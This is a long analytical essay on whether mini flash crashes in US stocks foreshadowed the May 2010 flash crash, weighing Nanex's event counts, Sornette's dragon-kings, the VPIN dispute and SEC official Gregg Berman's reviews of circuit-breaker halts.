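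BP had much better evidence from eight earlier incidents in which flammable material escaped from the same vent stack. Staff did not enter three of them in any company database and recorded the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated two of the releases as safety incidents according to the main text of the CSB's report, but none according to its summary. Because the releases hurt far fewer people than ordinary accidents did, they ranked low in a record organised by injuries, though they would have been near the top if incidents had been organised by mechanism.

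### Dragon-kings

Extrapolating from small failures to large ones assumes that the same process produces both. *Prediction* (2010) describes the simplest version of this view, in which a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop growing. Small events would then show how often to expect a large one, but the start of a large event would be indistinguishable from the start of a small one.

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009), a physicist who studies financial crashes, argues that some of the largest events are larger or more frequent than the pattern of smaller events would suggest, because an additional mechanism helps to produce them. He calls these events dragon-kings.

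Suppose a market has had 1,000 falls of at least 1% and ten of at least 10%. If the power law that fits these counts also holds for larger falls, there should be about one of at least 30%. Five such falls would suggest that something makes very large falls more likely, such as investors who borrow to buy stocks and have to sell once their losses reach a certain size. Small falls would not set off those forced sales, so even a complete record of small falls would not reveal the danger.

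The way researchers define an event can hide such a mechanism. Five consecutive daily falls of 4% look unremarkable in a list of daily price changes, but together they make a fall of 18.5%. For this reason, Sornette measures whole runs of losses, and he finds that the largest runs in financial markets do not fit the pattern of the rest. He reports similar outliers in five other areas, including earthquakes and epileptic seizures.

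If Sornette is right, counts of small failures can badly underestimate the risk of a large one. But large failures may also have their own warning signs. Sornette thinks many dragon-kings occur when a system is close to a tipping point, where a small change can have a very large effect. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, lists signs that a system is approaching one: it recovers more slowly from shocks, its parts move together more closely, and its fluctuations grow. An observer would have to look for those changes instead of counting small failures.

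Sornette says his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese stocks. He does not say how many false alarms the group gave, so these successes are hard to evaluate. Showing that extreme events break a pattern is also difficult, because there are so few of them and the result can depend on how researchers define an event.

Small failures can still be good evidence about a disaster when people understand the mechanism. Sornette's own example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after launching at 2°C. Engineers had data from earlier flights showing that the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets suffered more damage in cold weather. That damage had not destroyed a shuttle, but its relationship with temperature was a reason to delay the launch.

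## Were mini flash crashes precursors to the crash of May 2010?

Mini flash crashes were weak precursors of the May 2010 crash at best. Thousands of them preceded it, and thin order books played a part in both. But mini flash crashes had become less common by May 2010, so counting them would not have predicted the larger crash. They also lacked most of the mechanisms that spread the larger crash from one market to hundreds of securities. Nobody had published a count in time for regulators to use it.

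### Precedence and prediction

Mini flash crashes clearly preceded the crash of May 2010. Nanex recorded 16,628 of them from 2006 to 2009. Those on 6 May 2010 do not count as earlier events, since many were probably part of the crash.

It is much harder to show that mini flash crashes could have been used to predict the May crash. In the rest of 2010 there were about six a day. If they had come at random times at that rate, only one trading day in 400 would have had none. The likelihood ratio for "at least one mini flash crash today" would then be at most 1 / 0.9975, or 1.0025, which is almost no evidence. The actual events came in bursts, so there were probably more days without any, but even if a fifth of all days had had none, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.25.

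Even if regulators had kept a live count of mini flash crashes, an alarm set to sound when the four-month average passed 20 a day would not have sounded just before the May 2010 crash. The average for January to April 2010 was at most 16 a day, though an average over four months could have missed a short burst in the last weeks. The alarm would have sounded in autumn 2008, when the average for September to November was 74 a day, but no market-wide flash crash followed for 17 months.

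No statistical test can settle the question, because the data include only one market-wide flash crash. It came 19 months after mini flash crashes peaked. The data cover about 60 months, so an unrelated crash would have had about a one in 60 chance of coming the month after the peak. A crash in that month would have been modest evidence of a link if someone had predicted the timing in advance. But anyone who chooses the delay afterwards can find one that fits, and could equally argue that the decline in 2009 was the warning.

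Mini flash crashes were most common when prices were volatile, and traders could already measure volatility directly. A count of mini flash crashes would be useful only if it predicted larger crashes better than volatility alone does.

### Johnson's chart and the cracked aircraft

Johnson and colleagues made the best-known case for a link between mini flash crashes and market-wide instability. They plotted the running totals of sudden falls and rises beside a curve for the instability of the whole market, and saw signs that these events and the instability were connected over weeks, months and even years. They compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage, which can accompany or even precede a piece breaking off.

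They linked mini flash crashes to the financial crisis, not to the May 2010 crash. They called the events "fractures" and suggested a hidden relationship with the slow breaking of the financial system after 2006. Their main evidence, apart from the chart, was that the events were concentrated in financial stocks.

A running total is a poor way to look for such a link, because it can never fall. Nanex's yearly figures show the problem.

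| Year | Events in the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 462 | 462 |
| 2007 | 5,032 | 5,494 |
| 2008 | 8,419 | 13,913 |
| 2009 | 2,715 | 16,628 |
| 2010 | 1,818 | 18,446 |

The correlation with the calendar year is 0.97 for the running total, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but 0.02 for the yearly counts. Anything that grew steadily over those five years would match the running total about as well.

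Mini flash crashes and the financial crisis were still associated, since both were at their worst in autumn 2008. But the crisis could have caused the mini flash crashes. Investors were worried about banks, so bank shares became volatile and traders were less willing to leave large orders in the order book. The timing fits this explanation better than the idea that mini flash crashes were a warning, because their number more than doubled between September and October 2008, after Lehman Brothers had failed. Rises were also about as common as falls, and a 2% jump in a bank's shares within a second is not an obvious sign that the bank is in trouble.

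Another weakness of the aircraft comparison is that a price that drops and recovers leaves behind nothing like a crack in metal. A crack remains after the flight and can grow each time the crew pressurises the cabin, so engineers have reason to add up the damage. Golub and colleagues found wider spreads for at least a minute after mini flash crashes, but no one has shown that a mini flash crash leaves a stock weaker the following month.

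Johnson and colleagues' own results also make it harder to extrapolate from mini flash crashes to a large crash. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from small ones because one law fits both. The power law that Johnson and colleagues tested no longer fit once they included events shorter than about a second. They attributed those events to machines alone, but the May 2010 crash to a mixture of people and machines. If they are right, most mini flash crashes came from a different process than the large crash did.

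A different distribution doesn't rule out a shared weakness. They advised regulators not to treat very short and very long disturbances as separate problems, because a rule meant to calm one could make the other worse. The caution is reasonable, but the chart does not establish it.

### What the two kinds of failure had in common

The table compares a typical mini flash crash with the May 2010 crash.

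| Feature | Mini flash crash | May 2010 crash |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | One stock, usually on one exchange | Stock-index futures, then hundreds of securities |
| Order book | Often thin, sometimes for less than a second | Thinning for hours in the E-mini, then nearly empty in many stocks |
| Large order | Often a sweep order | A program that sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes before the halt |
| Better prices elsewhere | Often, on other exchanges | None for the E-mini, which had only one exchange |
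| Arbitrage between futures and stocks | No known role | Carried the fall from Chicago to the stock market |
| Late data | Quotes sometimes out of date by a fraction of a second | NYSE quotes up to 24 seconds late, by Nanex's figures |
| Market makers | Some cancel their quotes briefly | Many leave for minutes at a time |

Thin order books are the strongest link between mini flash crashes and the crash of May 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a model by Huang and Wang that could apply to either. Market makers find it costly to be present all the time, so they keep their capacity to take on risk too low to absorb a sudden rush of sell orders. When one arrives, the price has to fall far enough to tempt them to buy more. This can happen without any bad news. The model fits the E-mini on 6 May, when the mutual fund wanted to sell far more than short-term traders were willing to hold.

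But the model explains a general shortage of buyers, like the one in the E-mini, whereas many mini flash crashes happened while there were willing buyers on other exchanges.

The splitting of trading among exchanges did matter in the second half of the crash. A study by Madhavan, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that the exchange-traded funds that traded at absurd prices, far from any real bid, tended to be those whose trading was split among many exchanges. Wood, Upson and McInish, whose work Golub and colleagues describe, found that traders used more sweep orders as liquidity fell on 6 May, which sped up the decline and later the recovery. They suggested that regulators consider suspending sweep orders when the whole market is volatile. Sweep orders also started about two-thirds of mini flash crashes, so this part of the mechanism appears in both kinds of crash.

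Mini flash crashes mostly lack the features that made the May crash so large. In May, arbitrageurs moved the fall from futures to stocks, and Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual price relationship between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may then have broken down. Cespa and Foucault suggest how illiquidity could spread between securities. Traders use the price of one security to judge the value of another. If the first market becomes illiquid, they learn less from its price and offer less liquidity in the second, which makes the second price less informative too. This cycle has little time to begin when a fall in one stock is over in 400 milliseconds.

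### Simultaneous events

Some mini flash crashes affected several stocks together, and these resemble the May 2010 crash more closely. Braun and colleagues counted how many of their 5,529 events occurred within the same second.

| Events in the same second | Number of seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,514 |
| 2 | 372 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |

In total, 448 of the 4,962 affected seconds, or 9%, had more than one event. We can check whether chance explains this by counting pairs. Two events in a second make one pair, three make three pairs, and so on, which gives 757 pairs in all. If n events fall at random over S seconds, the expected number of pairs is:

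n × (n − 1) / (2 × S)

If the 5,529 events had been spread at random over the roughly 11.8 million seconds of regular trading in 2007 and 2008, we would expect about 1.3 pairs to fall in the same second. Events tend to cluster in volatile months and near the opening and close, which makes coincidences more likely. But even if all of them had happened at random times in the first and last half-hours of trading days in October 2008, we would expect only 185 pairs.

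Many of these events must therefore have been connected, though not necessarily because one stock's fall set off another's. Some pairs were falls in the same stock on different exchanges, and others could have followed a news report or a single firm's sale of several stocks. The records give times only to the second, so they can't show which event in a group came first.

The largest group was eight sudden falls in energy stocks on 10 December 2008, spread over four exchanges. It was much wider than a typical mini flash crash but far smaller than the crash of May 2010, which hit hundreds of securities.

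Groups like this matter because Brogaard et al. and Bellia et al. found that fast traders tend to trade against a price move when it affects one stock, but with it when it affects several. A record of mostly single-stock events would therefore be falsely reassuring, because prices often recovered quickly in those events with help from traders who were likely to help less in a wider fall.

The E-mini evidence complicates this. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on the three days before the crash, HFTs tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. When they were net buyers in one second, the price usually rose in the next and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. One explanation is that they reacted faster than other traders and took offers that were about to become out of date. This pattern also held on 6 May, so account records from ordinary days would have shown regulators how HFTs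 were going to behave, but not that traditional market makers, who normally bought as the price fell, would change their behaviour.

If any mini flash crashes deserved attention as precursors, it was the simultaneous ones, because they involved trouble in several stocks at once, as did most of the damage in the May crash. Braun and colleagues published their count of these events in 2017, seven years after the crash, so it could not have served as a warning.

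### What people knew before May 2010

Anyone with a full record of trades could have found mini flash crashes before Nanex did in late 2010, but they were easy to overlook. The 2,919 events in October 2008 lasted 432 milliseconds on average, or about 21 minutes in total, spread over thousands of stocks and a month of trading.

In January 2010, the SEC was already seeking public comment on the risks of fast trading in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*. It asked whether many trading firms might use similar strategies, lose money at the same time and cause large price swings. It also asked whether to extend trade-through protection to bids and offers below the best ones. Golub and colleagues later blamed the lack of this protection for most mini flash crashes, so the SEC had identified the gap without knowing its effects.

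In the same document, the SEC wrote that stock markets had "performed well" in autumn 2008 and that investors could generally trade at the displayed prices. Mini flash crashes were at their peak then, but they took up so little trading time that the statement was still broadly true.

According to the SEC Historical Society, the release drew less discussion than its supporters had hoped, and those who responded opposed protecting deeper quotes. Most public concern was about flash orders, which let selected traders see an order a fraction of a second before everyone else.

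Some critics closely anticipated what would happen in May. *Unusual Market Activity* (Kaufman, 2010), an article from the week after the crash, quotes speeches that Kaufman gave as a US senator in September 2009. He asked whether the new market makers would keep trading in a crisis or "shut off the machines and walk away", and worried that some firms were skipping the checks that stop faulty programs from sending orders. In November 2009 he wrote to the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, to complain that the agency could not see what high-frequency traders were doing.

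In 1990 Congress gave the SEC the power to collect data on large traders. As Kaufman recounted, the agency proposed rules in 1991 and 1994 but never adopted them, and made a new proposal only on 14 April 2010. Those data would have helped to identify who was behind a mini flash crash, but Nanex needed only prices and times to find one.

Leuchtkafer (2010), a critic of high-frequency trading, gave the SEC a more detailed warning on 16 April. He wrote that when a stock is under heavy selling, a high-frequency market maker keeps buying until it holds more than it wants, then cancels its bid and sells aggressively into the falling market. He argued that such a firm supplies liquidity gradually over the day but demands it in short bursts, when other traders can least spare it. He added that these firms were free to leave the market altogether. In the crash three weeks later, high-frequency firms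 both sold aggressively and withdrew from the market.

He based this argument on the incentives of trading firms and on the price swings of 2008, and did not mention mini flash crashes. Kaufman likewise based his warnings on the structure of the market. Both men anticipated the factors that would amplify the crash without relying on a record of small failures, though neither could say when it would happen.

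The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) did use small failures as warnings. This March article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago described several accidents:

- In 2002 a trader at the investment bank Bear Stearns entered a sale of $4 billion instead of $4 million, and the Dow Jones index dropped 100 points.
- In 2003 an employee of a US trading firm switched on an algorithm by mistake. The firm was insolvent within 16 seconds and took 47 minutes to notice.
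- In 2007 a change to a program at the bank Credit Suisse sent 600,000 messages to the NYSE in 20 minutes and badly slowed the exchange.

The Chicago Fed reasoned that faster trading would allow similar errors to do more damage, and that one program's wrong price could cause another to trade wrongly. It was particularly concerned about firms that sent orders straight to an exchange without checks on price and size. This approach to small failures is sound because it starts from how each one happened. But checks for mistyped orders would not have stopped the mutual fund's program on 6 May, because it followed its operators' instructions.

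In a speech that the brokerage Themis Trading reposted, Kaufman said the article had argued that high-frequency trading was a systemic risk. The article was more cautious, saying that the extent to which fast trading amplified such risks was a major issue for regulators.

### Why trading firms saw little danger

Trading firms and many academics also looked at the events of 2008 but reached the opposite conclusion. Angel, Harris and Spatt wrote in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (February 2010) that the stock market's mechanics had worked very well in the crisis. The Security Traders Association said on 22 April that markets were functioning properly (Mondo Visione, *Security Traders Association Outlines Principles To Drive Market Structure*, 2010). GETCO (2010), a large high-frequency market maker, called markets "resilient and robust" on 27 April, nine days before the crash.

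GETCO argued that its share of trading had been higher in autumn 2008 than ever before. Spreads would have widened if firms like it had left the market, and GETCO said they had stayed fairly steady. This is decent evidence that market makers did not leave for hours or days, but we can infer little from it about whether they left for half a second, or when prices fell fast enough to trigger their automatic stops.

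Allston Trading, Hudson River Trading, Quantlab Financial and RGM Advisors (2010) gave the fullest answer to the SEC's question about similar strategies. In a joint letter of 23 April, they said firms like theirs were unlikely to make markets unstable. They held small positions and hedged many of them, and they believed competition had made their strategies diverse.

Small positions protect a firm from ruin, but they also limit how much it can buy when everyone else is selling. On 6 May, HFTs could make the crash worse without going bankrupt, just by no longer buying once they held a few thousand contracts.

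The evidence for diverse strategies came from a study by RGM Advisors, which applied a variance ratio test to about 3,000 US stocks from 2006 to 2009. If prices move at random, the variance of ten-second price changes should be ten times the variance of one-second changes. If moves tend to reverse, the ratio will be lower. RGM found that price movements had become closer to random, and the firms argued that this would not have happened if many traders were using identical strategies.

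The study covered most of the known mini flash crashes but was badly suited to detecting them. It sampled prices once a second, so a fall that reversed in 400 milliseconds could begin and end between samples. It used the best quotes across four exchanges, which would hide a fall on one of them. It also left out the first and last ten minutes of each day, when mini flash crashes were especially common. An average over four years also can't show how strategies behave in the worst few minutes.

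These firms had an interest in avoiding new rules. Kaufman reported that the chief executive of the BATS exchange had urged high-frequency traders to send the SEC letters on common themes. Kaufman's staff read nearly a hundred letters from the industry, and the vast majority said that markets had performed exceptionally well. Such letters are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. On 6 May, Leuchtkafer wrote to the SEC again, pointing out that Angel had said less than a week earlier that the market structure was "working better than ever".

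It is hard to say whether Nanex's count would have changed anyone's mind. Critics could have presented 2,919 failures in one month as proof that the market was fragile, and trading firms could have replied that the market had survived all of them during a financial crisis. To choose between these readings, regulators would have needed to know why the failures happened and whether they could spread.

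### The dispute over VPIN

Some researchers believe there was a better warning in the E-mini itself. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) describes VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), a measure that estimates how one-sided trading has become. One-sided trading suggests that better-informed traders are active, and market makers tend to lose money when they trade with them. If market makers lose enough, they may leave the market.

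To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into blocks of equal volume V, estimates how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers, and averages the differences over the last n blocks:

VPIN = sum of |sell volume − buy volume| / (n × V)

If a block of 1,000 contracts has 700 sales and 300 purchases, its contribution is 400 / 1,000, or 0.4. A value of 0 means that buying and selling are balanced, and 1 means that all trading within each block is in one direction. The measure updates more often when trading is heavy because blocks fill faster.

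Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was historically high before the May crash and suggested that it could help signal trouble. Kirilenko and colleagues describe their claim as being that VPIN reached abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. That would be a far more useful warning than a peak in mini flash crashes 19 months earlier.

Andersen and Bondarenko disputed it in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They calculated that VPIN reached its record after the crash, not before it, and predicted short-term volatility poorly. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they added that the measure rises and falls with trading volume and volatility because of how it works. Once they adjusted for current volume and volatility, it did not help predict future volatility.

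The way VPIN sorts trades helps to explain this. Easley and colleagues divide the volume in each short period into buying and selling according to how far the price moved compared with its usual movement, rather than labelling each trade. If the price drops by two standard deviations, the formula counts about 98% of the volume as selling, even if the true split was equal. Large price moves therefore push VPIN up whether or not trading is one-sided.

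Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, a rejoinder with the same main title, that their critics had tested a method they did not recommend, and said that independent research supported them. The method does matter, since Andersen and Bondarenko agree that VPIN's relationship with volume and volatility depends on how one calculates it. But the objection about volatility is more serious than the disagreement over when VPIN peaked, because a measure that mostly repeats what volatility already shows is of little use as a warning, even if it was high on the afternoon of the crash.

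According to a talk summary from Imperial College London, VPIN gave no information about future volatility that wasn't already in the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. The speaker concluded that warning systems should monitor the order book directly.

Looking for warning signs on 6 May 2010 would have meant monitoring the bids for E-mini contracts, which dwindled for hours before the crash. Only the exchange could see all of these bids. To use such a drop as an alarm, the exchange would also need to know how often similar drops happened on days without a crash.

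## Why did US regulators reject the precursor reading?

The best-known rejection came from the SEC's Gregg Berman, who argued that sudden moves in single stocks mostly followed news or human mistakes, whereas the May crash became so severe because market makers withdrew. He was probably right about what started many of the moves, but his argument does not explain why ordinary mistakes could push prices so far.

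### Berman's review of 104 price moves

Two rules that followed the May 2010 crash made sudden moves in single stocks much easier to notice. The single-stock circuit breaker paused trading for five minutes if a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes. The other rule set out when exchanges would cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, made at prices far from the market. The exchanges published notices of these halts and trade reviews. Journalists, traders and academics began to call the events mini flash crashes and to treat each one as a small repeat of 6 May.

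In September 2011, Berman compared that idea with the notices, saying his views were his own, not the SEC's. The circuit breaker halted trading 43 times in 29 stocks from June 2010 to May 2011. From August 2010 to May 2011, exchanges also reviewed 61 price spikes that had not caused a halt, apparently because the rule did not yet cover the stock or the spike came too early or too late in the day.

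Seventeen of these 104 events coincided with news about the company. In 16 of them, the information came from the media, websites or rumours, so the usual practice of pausing a stock before a company's announcement could not have helped.

Berman believed that many of the other events were order-entry mistakes. Some people typed the wrong stock symbol. Others entered the wrong limit price, and a single misplaced digit can make an order that would have waited in the book trade immediately at almost any price. Some orders were plainly too big for the available bids or offers. In other cases, a program or its operator seemed to have sent a block of orders by accident. None of the events appeared to come from market makers suddenly withdrawing.

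Berman saw this as the crucial difference from the May crash, in effect denying that the small events shared its mechanism. If market makers also kept withdrawing from single stocks, as they had in May, the same weakness might be appearing on a small scale every week. But if the small events began with news and typing errors, looking like the May crash on a price chart would make them poor evidence about the next large one.

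Berman also thought that a wrong diagnosis could lead to a wrong rule. Regulators who believe that market makers are abandoning stocks at random will look for ways to keep them trading, but this would not prevent errors such as typing the wrong symbol. The value of a halt also depends on the cause. When market makers have left in confusion, a halt gives them time to assess the situation and return. After a mistyped order, the price can often correct itself within moments, and a five-minute halt only delays the correction. Berman therefore favoured a proposed system of price bands, which would let a price recover before a full halt began.

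Berman found further evidence in August 2011. A rating agency had downgraded US government debt, prices swung wildly and trading volume approached record highs. But only a handful of stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, set off their circuit breakers, and he saw no disorderly trading like that of 6 May. One volatile week is a limited test, though, and he had heard that liquidity did not rise with volume.

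The causes he gave are less certain than the counts. He gave no figure for how many of the remaining 87 events were typing errors. The 61 reviewed spikes were also likely to include many mistakes, because the markets reviewed them to decide whether to cancel the trades, so typing errors may have been less common among sudden price moves in general.

### The 2013 speech and the Credit Suisse figures

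Several sharp falls in share prices in the spring of 2013 revived the argument. In April, shares of the software company Symantec dropped 10% within seconds. On 17 May, the oil company Anadarko Petroleum, worth $45 billion, briefly lost 99% of its market value in the last minute of trading. A week later, shares of the utilities American Electric Power and NextEra Energy each fell by more than half in the first minute of trading.

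In his June 2013 speech *Transformational Technologies, Market Structure, and the SEC*, Berman argued that the evidence did not support a popular belief about sudden price spikes. The belief was that they were signs of a broken market and "precursors to another market-wide flash crash", in the way that tremors may come before a large earthquake.

Berman blamed most of the spikes on human carelessness and a lack of checks. A trader might add an extra zero to an order, or a portfolio manager might accidentally have a large order executed all at once instead of gradually. According to Carrier Management, a trade publication for insurers, he also reported that high-frequency trading had neither caused nor amplified the cases the SEC had examined. This went further than his 2011 speech because it covered how large the moves became as well as how they started.

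The SEC's later investigation of the broker Merrill Lynch supported him on the most extreme of these cases. With less than a minute of trading left, one of the firm's traders had entered an order to sell 400,000 Anadarko shares at any price, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) listed at least 15 disruptions that the firm's erroneous orders caused between late 2012 and mid-2014.

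Ana Avramovic, an analyst at the bank Credit Suisse, also found that computer errors rarely caused circuit-breaker halts. Her study covered halts from June 2010 to December 2012 and left out very cheap and rarely traded stocks. The percentages below are from Financial Advisor's *Sudden Stock Crashes Mostly Show Human Error, SEC’s Berman Says*, which gives a number only for the last row. The other two are calculated from it.

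| Cause of the halt | Share | Number of halts |
|---|---|---|
| News | 85% | About 300 |
| Human error | 9% | About 30 |
| Bad print (a quote at an extreme price, suggesting an algorithm was responsible) | 6% | 21 |

These figures fit Berman's view that faulty programs seldom caused halts, but not his emphasis on human error, since news was nine times as common a cause as human error. In his review, news accounted for only 16% of the events. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this gap. The circuit breaker covered all listed stocks from August 2011, including small companies whose prices can jump on news, and Berman's total included the spikes that exchanges had reviewed as possible mistakes.

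A stock that rises 10% on a takeover report and stays there has not had a flash crash. The large share of news-driven halts in the Credit Suisse study is therefore better evidence that halts are a poor record of mini flash crashes than that mini flash crashes are harmless.

### Two different sets of events

Berman and the researchers who used Nanex's data were mostly counting different things. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) describes how the circuit breaker worked, so the breaker can be compared with Nanex's criterion.

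| | Nanex criterion | Single-stock circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Price change | More than 0.8% | At least 10% for large companies, and 30% or 50% for less heavily traded stocks |
| Time allowed | 1.5 seconds | Five minutes |
| Ten price ticks in one direction | Required | Not required |
| Stocks covered | All listed US stocks in Nanex's count | S&P 500 from June 2010, Russell 1000 added in September 2010, all others in August 2011 |
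| Time of day | No limit in the rule itself | 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. |

A stock that slides 10% over four minutes after bad news would set off the circuit breaker but would not normally meet the Nanex criterion. A drop of 3% in half a second could meet the criterion without coming close to a halt. On 22 April 2013, one of Merrill Lynch's mistaken orders pushed Google's shares down by almost 3% in less than a second, which was a large move by Nanex's standard but too small to trigger a 10% rule. The circuit breaker also did not operate in the first 15 or last 25 minutes of the day, when mini flash crashes were most common.

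Nanex recorded about six mini flash crashes a day outside May 2010. At that rate, there would have been roughly 1,500 in the year to May 2011, about 14 times as many as Berman's 104 events. If only half of Nanex's events met its full criterion, as the check by Golub and Keane suggests, there would still have been seven times as many.

Berman had good reason to study the halts, because he was answering people who called them mini flash crashes. But his sample contained only the most extreme moves, and mistakes may be especially common among those. A typical mini flash crash of 2% or 3% can come from an ordinary order in a thin order book. His conclusion therefore doesn't extend to the thousands of smaller moves, and Nanex's count doesn't refute his findings about the large ones.

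### Progress Energy and the missing digit

A typing error can explain why a share price started to fall without explaining why it fell so far, as with Progress Energy on 27 September 2010. The stock was trading at about $44.57 just before 1 p.m., then fell 90% to $4.57. Nasdaq blamed a trading firm that had entered the wrong limit price, according to *Progress Energy joins flash crash crowd (Updated)* (Barr, 2010).

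The two prices differ by a single digit. The trader may have meant to type 44.57 and left out one of the fours. This is a guess, but it would explain why the fall stopped exactly at the order's limit.

The wrong limit allowed a sale at $4.57, but the price could fall that far only if the order used up every higher bid available to it. Here are two invented order books that receive the same mistyped order to sell 1,000 shares.

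| Bid | Shares waiting in a thin book | Shares waiting in a full book |
|---|---|---|
| $44.57 | 300 | 3,000 |
| $44.50 | 200 | 3,000 |
| $40.00 | 200 | 500 |
| $20.00 | 100 | 500 |
| $4.57 | 500 | 500 |

In the full book, all 1,000 shares sell for $44.57, and the trader may never notice the mistake. In the thin book, the first four bids take 800 shares and the last 200 sell for $4.57. The typing error is the same in both cases, so the 90% fall in the thin book is due entirely to the amplifier, the shortage of bids.

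The real order book for Progress Energy was probably thin, since several seconds could pass without a trade. Nasdaq also reported that it had sent none of the trades to other exchanges, so any better bids there went unused.

Computers may also contribute to a crash that starts with a human mistake. The exchanges told the company's chief financial officer that a wrong keystroke had set off a trading algorithm. The company's head of investor relations saw in the trading records that activity had risen to hundreds of trades a second before the price fell. Either a single large order or programs reacting to one another could have produced that burst, and the public explanation did not establish which had happened.

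The circuit breaker did not prevent the fall. A 10% drop would have taken the price to about $40, but trades went through at a ninth of that price. Themis Trading's *PGN; Latest Mini Flash Crash* (2010) attributed the fall to trades already on their way when the price reached the limit. According to the chief financial officer, the halt took effect on the New York Stock Exchange before other exchanges could stop trading, and the price kept falling on Nasdaq.

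Two weeks earlier, a similar mechanism had amplified a fall in shares of the steel company Nucor, with no reported typing error. Fortune's *Nucor’s single stock flash crash (updated)* (2010) reports the explanation given by CBSX, a small stock exchange in Chicago. CBSX received a large order, filled what it could at its best price and sent the rest to other exchanges, which filled only part of it. The remainder came back and used up every order in CBSX's book, down to one cent.

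Nucor had warned that morning that its quarterly earnings would drop sharply, so someone sorting events by their trigger could reasonably attribute this one to news. But disappointing earnings cannot make a large steel company worth a cent a share, and a list of triggers leaves out the most important part of the event, which is how the price fell that far.

Sal Arnuk, a partner at Themis Trading and a frequent critic of modern markets, objected to Berman's 2013 speech. He accepted that people might start the crashes, but asked why one mistyped order could move the share price of a large, heavily traded company so far. Berman's finding that market makers had not suddenly withdrawn is only a partial answer, because an order book can be too thin to absorb a mistake even if nobody has just left it.

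### The mistaken order for $10.8 billion

An error from 2004 suggests that an older kind of market could sometimes absorb much larger mistakes. Shortly after trading opened on 1 September, a trader sent the New York Stock Exchange an order to buy $10.8 billion of stocks instead of $10.8 million. The order was equal to about a third of the exchange's normal daily trading.

People on the trading floor still handled many orders at the time. They looked for more sellers and tried to confirm that the trader's order was genuine. His or her firm soon cancelled it. According to one critic, order books did not empty and the main stock indices did not jump. In May 2010, the E-mini fell by about 5% in a few minutes while the mutual fund's program sold contracts worth less than a fifth as much as the trader's order.

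The comparison supports the idea that delays and human checks can stop a trigger from becoming a crash, but it covers only two events, in different markets. The 2004 order was spread over many stocks, while the 2010 program sold a single product on a day when traders were already nervous. Checks in the older market also missed some mistakes, such as the Bear Stearns error of 2002.

The 2004 case shows that "human error" is an incomplete explanation for either kind of failure, because people made similar errors before markets became so fast. But it also doesn't show that mini flash crashes predicted the May crash.

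### What the SEC could see

In 2011 the SEC had no complete record of the orders behind a sudden price move. To investigate one, its staff had to ask the exchanges, FINRA and the firm involved. Berman acknowledged this in his speech that year. A new rule would let the SEC link all of a large trader's trades, but not its cancelled orders and quotes. The SEC needed those cancellations to establish whether market makers had withdrawn, so Berman's conclusion that they generally had not was tentative.

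In January 2013 the SEC became better able to check what had caused the spikes, because it began using MIDAS, a system that collects orders, changes, cancellations and trades from all the national exchanges. IR Impact's *SEC names flash crash specialist* reports that MIDAS let staff use the same kind of tools as advanced trading firms for the first time. FindKnowDo's *SEC Associate Director Gregg E. Berman Delivers Speech on Transformational Technologies* lists reconstructing past market events among the system's main uses. Berman's 2013 finding that excessive cancellations had not triggered the spikes was therefore better founded than his 2011 conclusion.

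MIDAS did not show which firm was behind each order, so it was hard to tell whether several firms' programs had reacted to one another or a single firm had sent all the orders. A separate project, the consolidated audit trail, would identify the firms, but it was badly delayed. In a hearing published by the Senate Banking Committee (2014), Senator Mark Warner complained that the SEC had twice given the exchanges more time to submit a plan.

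Rampton, Younglai and Spicer reported in 2010, in *"Quote stuffing" a focus in flash crash probe*, that the CFTC was reviewing Nanex's data. Nanex suspected that traders had flooded the market on 6 May with orders that they cancelled almost at once, a practice called quote stuffing. Berman rejected this as the cause of the May crash, according to *Quote stuffing not to blame for flash crash, Berman insists*. He and Nanex therefore already disagreed about the May crash when they came to interpret the mini flash crashes.

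Cui and Gozluklu later studied 54 halts in large companies' stocks between June 2010 and March 2013, leaving out those that followed scheduled company announcements. Trading volume, short-term volatility and spreads all rose sharply just before a halt. Wider spreads mean less liquidity, but they do not establish that market makers had left, because a large order that uses up the best bids also widens the spread.

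Cui and Gozluklu also supported Berman in finding that the halts were mostly isolated events, unlike the May crash. The halts did not tend to fall on days when the whole market was unusually volatile, and prices reversed quickly after sudden falls. Visa and Mastercard were the only related stocks to halt on the same day, and both halts followed a Federal Reserve proposal on debit card fees.

But they were not completely isolated. While one stock was halted, trading volume and short-term volatility rose in other stocks that traders tended to buy or sell alongside it. Pairs traders, for example, bet that two stocks with similar past prices will move back together after they drift apart. The effect was far milder than a crash, and the halt itself may have caused some of it. Still, it shows one way trouble in a single stock could spread to others.

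The Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading* (2013) also contains direct testimony that market makers' programs could all leave at once. David Lauer, who was working at a high-frequency trading firm on 6 May 2010, said his firm withdrew immediately because it did not trust its data and had no duty to stay. He argued that the market had become so fragile that one firm, or even one computer, could disrupt it. By then he was a consultant to a group campaigning for tighter rules and to a company building a rival trading venue, so his general conclusions deserve some caution. But his description of why his firm left agrees with what market makers told the SEC.

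### Why a recovered price is easy to dismiss

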